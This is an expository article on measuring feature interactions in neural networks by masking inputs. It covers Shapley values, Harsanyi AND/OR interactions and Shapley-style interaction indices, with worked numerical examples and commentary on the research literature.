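# Measuring feature interactions in neural networks by masking inputs

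## What is measured when inputs are masked

A feature interaction is the part of a model's output that several inputs produce jointly and that no smaller group of them accounts for. Such effects are common in neural networks, where the same word can raise a prediction next to one word and lower it next to another. One family of methods measures them with little knowledge of the network's internals. A researcher masks some of the inputs, runs the network, records the output, and repeats this for many combinations of inputs. The interactions are then calculated from the recorded outputs using formulas from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who earn something together might divide it. The inputs are treated as the players and the network's output as the earnings.

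### Reducing the network to one number

An image classifier produces a probability for every class. A language model produces one for every possible next token, a token being the word or word fragment that the model processes as a unit. The arithmetic needs a single number, so the researcher picks one output and ignores the rest. A common pick is the log-odds of the correct answer,

$$v = \log \frac{p}{1-p},$$

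where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that answer. An even chance comes out as 0, $p = 0.9$ as about 2.2 and $p = 0.99$ as about 4.6. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that score inputs, use a class's raw score instead, before the network converts its scores to probabilities.

This choice of scale can determine whether two words appear to interact. Suppose that each word on its own raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9, and that both together raise it to about 0.988. In log-odds, each word adds 2.2 and the two together add 4.4, so there is no interaction. In probabilities, each word adds 0.4 but the two together add only 0.488, so the second word adds just 0.088 once the first is present. The network is the same in both calculations, and the interaction appears in the second only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

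### Input variables and masked samples

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, and masking any one of them changes almost nothing. Researchers therefore group pixels into patches and treat each patch as one input variable, meaning a unit that they mask or keep as a whole. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) divide a map of intermediate values inside the network into an 8 by 8 grid of patches. In tabular data, the natural unit is a column.

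For text, the usual unit is the word. One practical reason to prefer words to tokens is that models can split the same text into different tokens, so scores over tokens would describe different units in different models. For example, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that the language model Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token.

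Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ input variables. A network has no setting for "nothing here": every input slot has to hold some value. To represent the absence of variable $i$, the researcher puts a baseline value $b_i$ in its place, perhaps a black patch or a special mask token. Keeping the variables in a set $S$ and masking all the others gives the masked sample $x_S$, which *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) spells out as

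$$(x_S)_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ b_i & \text{if } i \notin S. \end{cases}$$

The value function $v(S)$ is the single number the researcher records when the network runs on $x_S$. So $v(N)$ is the value for the unmasked input, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the value for the input with everything masked. Notation in this literature is easy to misread. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan et al., 2026) uses $S$ for the masked variables in its main text and for the kept ones in its appendix.

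### Joint effects and their sign

Qin and colleagues illustrate joint effects with the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Replacing "green" with a mask token removes the idiom. To use invented numbers, the log-odds of "beginner" might be 0 when either or both words are masked, and 4 when both are present.

Masking "green" in the full sentence lowers the model's output by 4 points, and so does masking "hand". These contributions sum to 8, but masking both words lowers the output by only 4. With both words masked, restoring either one alone adds 0. Assigning 2 points to each word gives the correct total, but two unrelated words worth 2 points each would be assigned the same values, so these values don't show that "green" and "hand" work only as a pair.

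The discrete derivative recovers it. For two variables $i$ and $j$ with everything else masked, it is

$$v(ij) - v(i) - v(j) + v(\emptyset),$$

where $v(ij)$ is short for $v(\{i,j\})$. The formula takes the gain from adding both variables, $v(ij) - v(\emptyset)$, and subtracts the gain from adding each alone. For "green hand" it gives 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 4, so the whole effect is joint. Regrouping the same four terms as $[v(ij) - v(i)] - [v(j) - v(\emptyset)]$ gives another reading: how much more $j$ adds when $i$ is present than when it is not.

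A positive pair effect means synergy, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) interpret a negative one as redundancy in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*. Another sentence from Qin and colleagues shows redundancy: "The service was terrible and the food was awful." Either adjective is enough to mark the review as negative. If each alone raises the score for "negative" from 0 to 3 and both together raise it to 4, the pair effect is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2.

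"Redundancy" is a loose name for a negative pair effect, which shows only that each variable adds less when the other is present. For example, if the score for a positive review is 3 with "good" alone, 0 with "not" alone and −3 with both, the pair effect is −6, even though "not" reverses "good" rather than repeating it.

The definition extends to any set $S$, and it need not start from an otherwise masked input. Let $T$ be the context, that is, the other variables left unmasked during the measurement. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, a paper on scoring sets of inputs, give the general form:

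$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(T \cup L).$$

The sum runs over every subset $L$ of $S$, including the empty one and $S$ itself, and the signs alternate with the subset's size. For three variables, the sum is the value for the triple, minus the values for the three pairs, plus the values for the three single variables, minus the value for the context alone. The formula follows from applying the two-variable idea repeatedly, so the joint effect of three variables is the amount by which the third changes the pair effect of the other two. The number of variables in $S$ is the order of the interaction.

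### The Shapley value

Most work on scoring inputs has stayed with one score per variable, and its standard tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a game. A small example shows how it works. Suppose a network has three input variables, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and these outputs on its eight masked samples:

| Variables kept | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
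|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Start with everything masked, unmask the variables one at a time, and credit each with the change in output at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so average over all orders. Three variables have six orders. Variable $a$ earns 1 in the two orders where it comes first, 3 when only $b$ precedes it, 1 when only $c$ does, and 6 in the two orders where it comes last. The average is 18/6 = 3. The same procedure gives $b$ a value of 2 and $c$ a value of 1. In general,

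$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $i$.

What recommends this average over others is a uniqueness theorem. Shapley proved that only one scoring rule has all of the following properties, usually stated as four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the whole change in output, $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. Here 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.
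- **Symmetry:** two variables that have the same effect in every context get the same score.
- **Linearity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a variable that never changes the output gets 0.

The four axioms of the Shapley value can be stated as three. Sobolev's entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics does this by wording the efficiency axiom so that it also covers variables without effect.

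Shapley values still do not reveal the joint effects. A second network in which $a$ always adds 3, $b$ always adds 2 and $c$ always adds 1, whatever else is present, has no interactions, yet its Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1, the same as those from the table. Scoring sets of variables directly would distinguish the two networks, but the theorem does not extend to sets. Tsai and colleagues note that many different rules satisfy the natural extensions of the four axioms to sets.

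### Why so many studies use ten variables

The Shapley formula needs $v(S)$ for every subset of $N$. Each variable is either kept or masked, so there are $2^n$ subsets, and each takes one run of the network. Ten variables need 1,024 runs, and twenty need over a million. The 64 patches of an 8 by 8 grid would need about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, which would take more than 500 million years at a thousand runs a second. Even for tabular data, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes exact Shapley values only for datasets with few features. A complete set of interaction scores, one for every subset, needs the same $2^n$ runs.

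Ten input variables is now a common compromise. For each prompt, Lou and colleagues choose ten words and run the language model 1,024 times. Computing the interactions from the outputs then takes another 30 to 60 seconds. Cheng and colleagues report that computing all the interactions for one input takes 35 to 40 seconds.

Studies differ in how they choose the ten variables. Cheng and colleagues draw them at random from the meaningful words of a sentence or the inner patches of an image. The image experiments in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) use the ten patches that rank highest on Integrated Gradients, a separate method for scoring single inputs. That selection favours variables that score highly on their own, so it could exclude a variable that matters only in combination with others before its interactions are measured.

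*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) justifies small selections by arguing that fewer than ten salient pieces of text often suffice to capture how a language model reaches its output. The argument depends on the study's aim of getting a stable average picture of interactions across many inputs. It would be much weaker support for a claim about a single sentence.

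Merging related words into phrases, as Qin and colleagues describe, also reduces the number of runs needed, because one variable then covers several words. Another option is to run only a sample of the combinations. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), a study of how adjectives in a prompt affect language models, scored 100 adjectives, which have $2^{100}$ possible combinations. It used 200 sampled combinations for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 runs per model. That was enough to identify the adjectives with large effects, but the estimates for adjectives with moderate effects stayed noisy.

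### The same pair in two contexts

A complete table of outputs still does not settle how strongly two variables interact. Take $a$ and $b$ in the three-variable example. With $c$ masked, their pair effect is

$$v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset) = 3 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 2.$$

With $c$ present, it is

$$v(abc) - v(ac) - v(bc) + v(c) = 6 - 1 - 0 + 0 = 5.$$

The two lines use the same network, input and pair, and they differ by 3, which is the joint effect of all three variables. For $a$ and $c$, the pair effect is 0 with $b$ masked and 3 with $b$ present, so whether they interact at all depends on the context.

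This matters for the ten-word studies because Lou and colleagues leave the words they did not select in place as a fixed background. If $c$ had been part of the background in the example, the measured effect of $a$ and $b$ would have been 5, and the 2 would never have appeared. When such a study reports an interaction "with everything else masked", only the rest of the ten words are masked.

Researchers disagree about how to handle the different contexts. The Harsanyi interaction is the pair effect with every other variable masked, which is 2 here. Shapley-style indices average the effect over contexts, which gives a value between 2 and 5. Another option is to fit a simpler function to the whole table and take the interactions from that function.

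They also disagree about what to put in place of a masked input. Sarpong and Commey treat this as a question of what absence means, and they distinguish a fixed baseline, values drawn from a reference distribution such as the training data, and values drawn to fit the remaining variables. Drawing values without regard to the remaining variables is guaranteed to agree with drawing them to fit only if the variables are statistically independent, and neighbouring words and pixels are not. Even with a fixed baseline, the result depends heavily on the value chosen. Of the eight outputs in the table, only $v(abc) = 6$ comes from an input without any baseline values, so a new baseline could change the other seven.

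## First view: every set of inputs has its own effect

Much of the research on interactions measured by masking comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, including work by Cheng and colleagues. The group holds that a network's output on a given input is a sum of separate effects, one for each set of input variables, and that each effect appears only when the whole set is present. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that recognizes a dog from three patches of its face. When all three patches are visible, the set adds some amount to the score for "dog", and masking any one of them removes that amount. The group calls this an AND interaction, after the logical operation whose result is true only when all its inputs are true.

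The group means this as a claim about what networks learn. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, call the effects "primitive inference patterns" and argue that a small number of them accounts for a network's outputs. They see these patterns as belonging to the network as a whole, whereas mechanistic interpretability studies the roles of individual neurons and circuits. They concede that other representations are possible, and that their method projects whatever the network computes onto this particular form.

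### The Harsanyi interaction

The formula for the size of each effect goes back to the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced it in 1963 in *A Simplified Bargaining Model for the n-Person Cooperative Game*:

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

This is the discrete derivative of $S$ with every other variable masked. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, and Ren, Li and colleagues call it a "causal effect" in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*.

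An equivalent definition is easier to use by hand. Take the rise in output when only $S$ is present, $v(S) - v(\emptyset)$, and subtract the effects of all the smaller non-empty sets inside $S$. What remains is $I(S)$. In the three-variable example, $v(a) = 1$, $v(ab) = 3$, $v(ac) = 1$, $v(abc) = 6$, and the other four outputs are 0. Working upwards from the small sets:

- $I(a) = 1$, and $I(b) = I(c) = 0$.
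- $I(ab) = 3 - 1 = 2$, $I(ac) = 1 - 1 = 0$ and $I(bc) = 0$.
- $I(abc) = 6 - 1 - 2 = 3$.

The alternating sum gives the same answer for the triple: 6 − 3 − 1 − 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3. So three effects describe the whole table. Variable $a$ adds 1 by itself, $a$ and $b$ together add a further 2, and all three together add a further 3. The network without interactions has the same Shapley values of 3, 2 and 1, but its only effects are $I(a) = 3$, $I(b) = 2$ and $I(c) = 1$.

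Switching on and off has an exact meaning here. Suppose a researcher sets $b$ to its baseline value and measures all the interactions again. Keeping $b$ and masking it now give the same output, so the terms with $b$ cancel the terms without it, and every set that contains $b$ gets an effect of 0. The sets without $b$ keep their earlier effects.

Papers differ in how they treat the empty set. Ren, Gao and colleagues first subtract $v(\emptyset)$ from every output, which makes $I(\emptyset)$ zero, while Ren, Li and colleagues let $I(\emptyset)$ equal $v(\emptyset)$. The choice doesn't change the effect of any other set, because a constant added to every output cancels out in the alternating sum.

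### Universal matching

Adding the effects back up recovers the outputs. With $a$ and $b$ kept, the active effects are $I(a)$ and $I(ab)$, and 1 + 2 = 3, which is $v(ab)$. With $a$ and $c$ kept, only $I(a)$ is active, and the output is indeed 1. The general statement is

$$v(S) - v(\emptyset) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} I(T) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq N.$$

The group calls this universal matching because it holds for all $2^n$ masked samples. Ren and colleagues prove it by counting how often each output appears.

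1. Include the empty set for the moment, with $I(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$, and replace each effect by its definition:

$$\sum_{T \subseteq S} I(T) = \sum_{T \subseteq S}\, \sum_{L \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|L|}\, v(L).$$

2. Collect all the copies of a single output $v(L)$. One copy appears for every set $T$ that contains $L$ and lies inside $S$. Such a $T$ consists of $L$ plus some number $m$ of the $k = |S| - |L|$ other variables in $S$. There are $\binom{k}{m}$ ways to pick them, and each copy carries the sign $(-1)^m$.

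3. The total coefficient of $v(L)$ is therefore

$$\sum_{m=0}^{k} \binom{k}{m} (-1)^m = (1-1)^k,$$

which is 0 whenever $k$ is at least 1. Only $L = S$ has $k = 0$, and then the sum has a single term, equal to 1.

4. Every output except $v(S)$ has cancelled, so the effects add up to $v(S)$. Moving the empty set's term $v(\emptyset)$ to the other side gives the theorem.

In the example, adding all the effects inside $\{a, b, c\}$ cancels $v(a)$, which has a plus sign in $I(a)$ and $I(abc)$ and a minus sign in $I(ab)$ and $I(ac)$.

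Ren and colleagues also prove that no other set of AND effects reproduces all the outputs. Matching the output with only $i$ kept means that $I(i)$ must be $v(i) - v(\emptyset)$. Once the single-variable effects are known, the output with only $i$ and $j$ kept determines the pair's effect, and the same reasoning determines the effects of larger sets in order of size.

Neither proof uses any property of neural networks, and both would work on $2^n$ random numbers. They therefore don't settle the dispute over whether matching shows that the effects are faithful to the network's reasoning. But matching random numbers would generally require nearly all of the $2^n$ effects, which is why the group puts so much weight on finding only a few large ones.

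### The axioms

Ren and colleagues list seven properties of the Harsanyi interaction, which they present as grounds for trusting it. Four of them are the Shapley axioms, carried over from single variables to sets. The dummy axiom changes the most: if a variable always adds the same amount, whatever else is present, every larger set that contains it has an effect of 0. The other three are new:

- **Anonymity:** renaming the variables renames the effects and changes nothing else.
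- **Recursion:** the effect of $S$ together with $i$ is the effect of $S$ measured with $i$ present, minus the effect of $S$ measured with $i$ masked.
- **Interaction distribution:** if the output is $c$ when all of $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, then $I(T) = c$ and every other effect is 0.

The recursion property accounts for the gap between the two effects of the pair $a$, $b$ in the example, 2 with $c$ masked and 5 with $c$ present: the difference is $I(abc)$. More generally, the discrete derivative of a set in any context is a sum of Harsanyi interactions:

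$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq T} I(S \cup L).$$

For the pair $ab$ with $c$ present, this gives $I(ab) + I(abc) = 2 + 3 = 5$. A measurement made in a larger context adds together more Harsanyi interactions. The group therefore treats these interactions as the elements that make up other scores.

### How the Shapley value divides the effects

The Shapley value is one such score. It splits every Harsanyi interaction equally among the members of the set:

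$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, credit this result to Harsanyi's 1963 paper. Ren and colleagues prove it with a page of algebra, but there is also a shorter argument. If we unmask the variables one at a time in a random order, the effect $I(S)$ enters the output when we unmask the last member of $S$, and the Shapley procedure credits all of it to that variable. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives an equal share.

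In the example, the shares add up to the Shapley values 3, 2 and 1:

| Effect | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(a) = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| I(ab) = 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I(abc) = 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Shapley values split each interaction equally among its inputs, which can hide effects that cancel out. In the earlier review, "good" alone scores 3, "not" alone scores 0 and the two together score −3, so the effects are 3 for "good" and −6 for the pair. Half of the −6 goes to "good", so its Shapley value is 3 − 3 = 0, the same as for a word that the network ignores. The Harsanyi interactions keep the 3 and the −6 separate.

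### OR interactions

Some inputs can stand in for each other. Li and Zhang use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose the score for "negative" is 0 with both adjectives masked and 3 with one or both present. The AND effects are 3 for "boring", 3 for "disappointing" and 3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3 for the pair. They add up to the correct score of 3, but it takes three effects, one of them negative, to express the single rule that either adjective is enough.

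The problem grows quickly with the number of interchangeable words. Write $z_i = 1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is masked. "At least one of $k$ words is present" is then

$$1 - (1-z_1)(1-z_2)\cdots(1-z_k),$$

and multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every non-empty set of words. For two words the result is $z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$. For ten words it has 1,023 terms, all of the same size, with plus signs on the sets of odd size and minus signs on the sets of even size. A researcher who looked only at AND effects would see a network full of complicated interactions where there was one simple rule.

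The group therefore adds a second kind of effect, the OR interaction, which is active when at least one member of the set is present. For a non-empty set $S$ its size is

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(N \setminus T),$$

where $v(N \setminus T)$ is the output with the variables in $T$ masked and all others kept. For the two adjectives, taken as the only variables, the formula gives −(3 − 3 − 3 + 0) = 3 for the pair and 0 for each word alone.

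This formula differs from Harsanyi's in that it has a leading minus sign and starts from the complete input and masks the members of $S$, instead of starting from the masked input and restoring them. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that an OR interaction becomes an AND interaction if one treats the baseline value as "present" and the original value as "absent". In the example, the review stops being negative only if both "boring" and "disappointing" are removed, so an OR between the words is an AND between their removals. The minus sign is there because removing both words takes 3 points away.

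OR effects can also match every output without any help from AND effects. Li and Zhang prove that their formula is the only one that does so using OR effects alone, just as Harsanyi's is the only one using AND effects alone. Here are both sets of effects for the three-variable example:

| Set | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c | Total size, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
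| AND effects only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| OR effects only | 6 | 5 | 3 | −5 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 28 |

Both rows reproduce all eight outputs exactly, so the Harsanyi interaction is unique only if we have already decided to use AND effects alone. The first row looks like the better description because it is shorter, and the group turns this preference for shorter descriptions into a procedure.

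### Extracting AND and OR effects together

Li and Zhang allow both kinds of effect at once and search for the mixture with the smallest total size. The procedure splits each of the $2^n$ outputs into two parts:

$$u_{\text{and}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) + \gamma_T, \qquad u_{\text{or}}(T) = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T) - \gamma_T.$$

Here $\gamma_T$ is an adjustable number, with a separate one for each masked sample. Harsanyi's formula applied to the first part gives the AND effects, and the OR formula applied to the second gives the OR effects. The two parts add up to $v(T)$ whatever $\gamma_T$ is, so every choice of these numbers yields a perfect match. With ten variables there are about 2,048 possible effects and only 1,024 outputs to pin them down. To settle the rest, an optimizer adjusts the $\gamma_T$ to minimize

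$$\sum_{S} |I_{\text{and}}(S)| + |I_{\text{or}}(S)|.$$

Li and Zhang usually start the search with every $\gamma_T$ at zero. In the three-variable example, this takes half of each row in the table, for a total of 3 + 14 = 17. Setting $\gamma_T = \tfrac{1}{2} v(T)$ moves everything into the AND part and lowers the total to 6. No mixture has a lower total, because every effect is active on the unmasked input, where the effects must add up to 6.

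The same search picks OR effects when their absolute values add up to less. In "The service was terrible and the food was awful", each adjective alone scored 3 and both together scored 4. The AND effects are 3 for each adjective and −2 for the pair, a total of 8 in absolute value. The OR effects replace that negative interaction with a positive effect of 2 when at least one adjective is present, plus 1 for each adjective, a total of 4.

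A further step removes what the group considers noise. The network's outputs fluctuate slightly, and high-order interactions magnify the fluctuations because they combine so many outputs. The procedure therefore replaces $v(T)$ with $v(T) - \delta_T$ in both parts and lets the optimizer choose the small corrections $\delta_T$. Li and Zhang suggest limiting each correction to 5% of $|v(N) - v(\emptyset)|$, and *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* uses 2%. Matching then holds only to within that tolerance.

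A 2% tolerance on each output can allow a very large change in an interaction. Suppose the input has ten variables and masking all of them lowers the output by 6. Each correction can then be at most 0.12. The AND effect of all ten variables is a sum of 1,024 outputs with alternating signs, so corrections that all shift the sum in the same direction could change it by about 123. An optimizer that minimizes the total can therefore erase even large high-order effects, whether they come from noise or from the network.

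The procedure favors sparse results, in which few effects differ noticeably from zero. It minimizes the penalty used in LASSO, a standard statistical method used mainly because it sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the objective "is designed to encourage sparsity" and leave it to experiments to show how sparse the results are in practice. They report averages of roughly 10 to 79 salient interactions per input, depending on the model, but they counted these interactions after searching for the shortest list. The averages are therefore not counts of the plain Harsanyi interactions, which are calculated without a search.

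The search also doesn't always arrive at the same list. Chen and colleagues ran it twice on one sentence with BERT, an early language model, starting from different values of $\gamma_T$, and kept the 100 largest interactions of each kind. The two runs had only 21% in common. Chen and colleagues attribute this to separate local minima with similar totals, but the total is a convex function of the $\gamma_T$, so all its local minima are equally low. Either several lists tie for the lowest total or the searches stopped early. Some ties are unavoidable because "all of $\{a\}$" and "at least one of $\{a\}$" mean the same thing, so the effect of a single variable can be listed as either kind.

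To fix this, they extract interactions from two or more networks together and add a penalty that is lower when the networks agree. For example, the added penalty is 2 if a set has an effect of 2 in both networks, but 4 if the effect is 2 in one and −2 in the other. The pruning study uses this version to compare a network before and after pruning. Extracting the interactions together makes the results more stable, but some of the agreement found between networks will be due to the penalty.

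### A network built from Harsanyi interactions

For an ordinary network, all of these calculations start from $2^n$ runs. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a network whose internal units are themselves Harsanyi interactions. Each unit depends on a particular set of input variables and outputs zero if any of them is masked. It does this by taking a weighted sum of selected units from the previous layer, but returning zero if any of those units is zero. Its set of input variables is the union of theirs, so later layers can represent larger sets. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units in all layers.

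One run on the unmasked input is then enough to compute $I(S)$ and the Shapley values. $I(S)$ is the sum of the weighted values of the units whose set is $S$, and the Shapley values come from dividing each unit's contribution equally among its input variables. Chen and colleagues checked these Shapley values against exact calculations with up to 12 variables and found errors of around $10^{-7}$ or less, which is rounding error. The network classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly on the MNIST dataset and 89.3% of small photographs on CIFAR-10. Shallow ShapNet, an earlier design that also gives exact values, reached only 40.2% and 20.5% because it can represent interactions among only a few variables.

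HarsanyiNet is a replacement for an ordinary network, not a way to find the interactions in one that is already trained, and its design limits how many interactions it can have. The version for tables has three layers of 100 units, so on census data with 12 columns it can use at most 300 of the 4,096 possible sets of columns. It still predicts income about as well as competing models, so a few hundred AND effects are enough for that task, but an ordinary network trained on the same data might solve it differently.

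## Second view: joint effects should be averaged over contexts

For ten words, the Harsanyi approach produces 1,023 effects, too many to read for one sentence, and measures each one with the rest of the ten masked. Shapley-style interaction indices give a shorter list, typically one score per variable and one per pair, or 55 scores for ten words. They also average a pair's joint effect over many contexts, because the effect on a nearly empty input may be a poor guide to the effect on the real input.

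*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren et al., 2025) argues that measuring a pair's effect with everything else masked ignores how much that effect can vary depending on which other variables are present. Quanshi Zhang co-wrote the paper, so the two views don't come from separate groups of researchers.

An example from Tsai and colleagues shows how unrepresentative the masked context can be. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person present adds 1 to the output, but every pair of people costs 0.1 because they may not cooperate. If we treat the people as input variables and absence as masking, the joint effect of any two people depends on who else is there:

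- With nobody else present, it is 1.9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.9.
- With one other person, it is 2.7 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.1.
- With two or more others, it is always −0.1.

The Harsanyi interaction of every pair is therefore 1.9, although on the full input any two people slightly reduce each other's contribution. A reader who looks only at the pairs gets the sign of this effect wrong. The Harsanyi interactions are still correct as a complete set, because those of larger groups account for the difference, starting with −3 for every group of three.

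### Why the Shapley axioms stop being enough

For single variables, the four Shapley axioms allow only one way to average. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give a short proof in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*. They consider an output that is 1 when every member of a set $R$ is present and 0 otherwise. Variables outside $R$ never change it, so the dummy axiom gives them 0. The members of $R$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Efficiency makes the scores add up to 1, so each member gets $1/|R|$. Apart from a constant, any value function is a sum of such outputs, each multiplied by a Harsanyi interaction, so linearity then determines the scores for any value function.

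The argument fails as soon as pairs get scores too. Let $R$ be $\{a, b, c\}$. Symmetry gives the three single variables a common score $s$ and the three pairs a common score $p$. Efficiency then requires only that

$$3s + 3p = 1.$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. It allows $s = 1/3$ and $p = 0$, which ignores interactions, but also $s = 0$ and $p = 1/3$, or $s = -1/6$ and $p = 1/2$.

Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) explain in *SHAP-IQ* that the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms require every score to be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the size of the set and the size of the context. The axioms don't determine the weights themselves, and the paper calls the choice of a unique index an open research question. Because of linearity, we can describe each proposed index completely by how it shares out one Harsanyi interaction $I(T)$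 among the smaller sets inside $T$.

### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen proposed the oldest of these indices for pairs in 1972. Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999, in *An Axiomatic Approach to the Concept of Interaction among Players in Cooperative Games*. Its formula is

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-|S|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\, \Delta_S v(T).$$

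The weights come from a random ordering, much like those of the Shapley value. We treat the members of $S$ as one item and shuffle it with the remaining variables. The index is the discrete derivative of $S$ in the context of the variables that come before this item, averaged over all orderings. For a single variable, it is the ordinary Shapley value.

The same ordering shows how the index uses Harsanyi interactions. If $T$ contains $S$, then $I(T)$ enters the discrete derivative only when all the other members of $T$ come before the glued item. There are $|T|-|S|$ of them, and the item is equally likely to take any position among them, so

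$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{I(T)}{|T|-|S|+1}.$$

In the three-variable example, the non-zero interactions are $I(a) = 1$, $I(ab) = 2$ and $I(abc) = 3$. The pair $ab$ scores 2 + 3/2 = 3.5, which is the mean of its effect without $c$ (2) and with $c$ (5). The pairs $ac$ and $bc$ score 3/2 = 1.5 each.

Grabisch and Roubens showed that only this index satisfies the linearity, symmetry and dummy axioms plus a recursive axiom, which resembles the recursion property of Harsanyi interactions but uses Shapley values. For a pair, the recursive axiom requires the score to equal the Shapley value of one variable when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always masked. When $b$ is always present, $a$ adds 3 or 6, depending on whether $c$ is present, so its Shapley value is 4.5. When $b$ is always masked, $a$ adds 1 either way, so its Shapley value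 is 1. The difference is 3.5, which matches the pair's score.

Tsai and colleagues find the recursive axiom less natural than Shapley's own axioms, because it mainly serves to force a unique answer. Gevaert and Saeys replace it with an axiom that is easier to defend. If the members of a set affect the output only when all of them are present, the set behaves like a single variable, so its interaction score should equal the score it would get if its members were merged into one variable.

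The main weakness of the index is that its scores don't add up to the output. The single scores in the example are the Shapley values 3, 2 and 1, which already add up to the output of 6. Adding the pair scores brings the total to 12.5, and adding the triple's score of 3 brings it to 15.5. The excess grows with the size of the interactions. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) gives the example of an output that is 1 when all $n$ variables are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair scores $1/(n-1)$, so the pair scores add up to $n/2$, which is 5 for ten variables.

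Gevaert and Saeys point out that this makes sense in the index's original setting. Players divide their earnings among themselves, and it would be odd to pay two people individually and then again as a pair. The pair scores are extra information about who works well with whom. They accept the opposite argument for explaining a model, because the aim there is to divide the output into separate effects of single inputs and of groups.

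### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index so that the scores would add up. The researcher first chooses a maximum order $k$, and only sets with at most $k$ variables get a score:

$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases} \Delta_S v(\emptyset) & \text{if } |S| < k \\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n} \displaystyle\sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \binom{n-1}{|T|}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T) & \text{if } |S| = k. \end{cases}$$

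Sets smaller than the maximum order $k$ keep their Harsanyi interactions. For a set of size $k$, the formula averages the discrete derivative over random orderings of all the variables. In each ordering, the context is the variables that come before every member of the set. The name refers to the Taylor series in calculus, which describes a function through its derivatives at one point, plus a remainder for what they miss. Here the point is the fully masked input, and the scores at order $k$ divide up the remainder.

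In place of the recursive axiom, Dhamdhere and colleagues require efficiency and a looser form of the interaction distribution axiom that Harsanyi interactions satisfy. If the output depends only on whether all of $T$ is present, a smaller set inside $T$ must still score 0, unless it has exactly $k$ members. In the earlier equation, this forces $s = 0$ and therefore $p = 1/3$. More generally, each interaction above the maximum order goes in equal shares to the sets of size $k$ inside it:

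$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \binom{|T|}{k}^{-1} I(T) \quad \text{for } |S| = k.$$

At maximum order 2, each of the three pairs in the example gets 1 from $I(abc) = 3$. So $ab$ scores 2 + 1 = 3, while $ac$ and $bc$ score 1 each. The single scores are 1, 0 and 0, and all the single and pair scores add up to 6.

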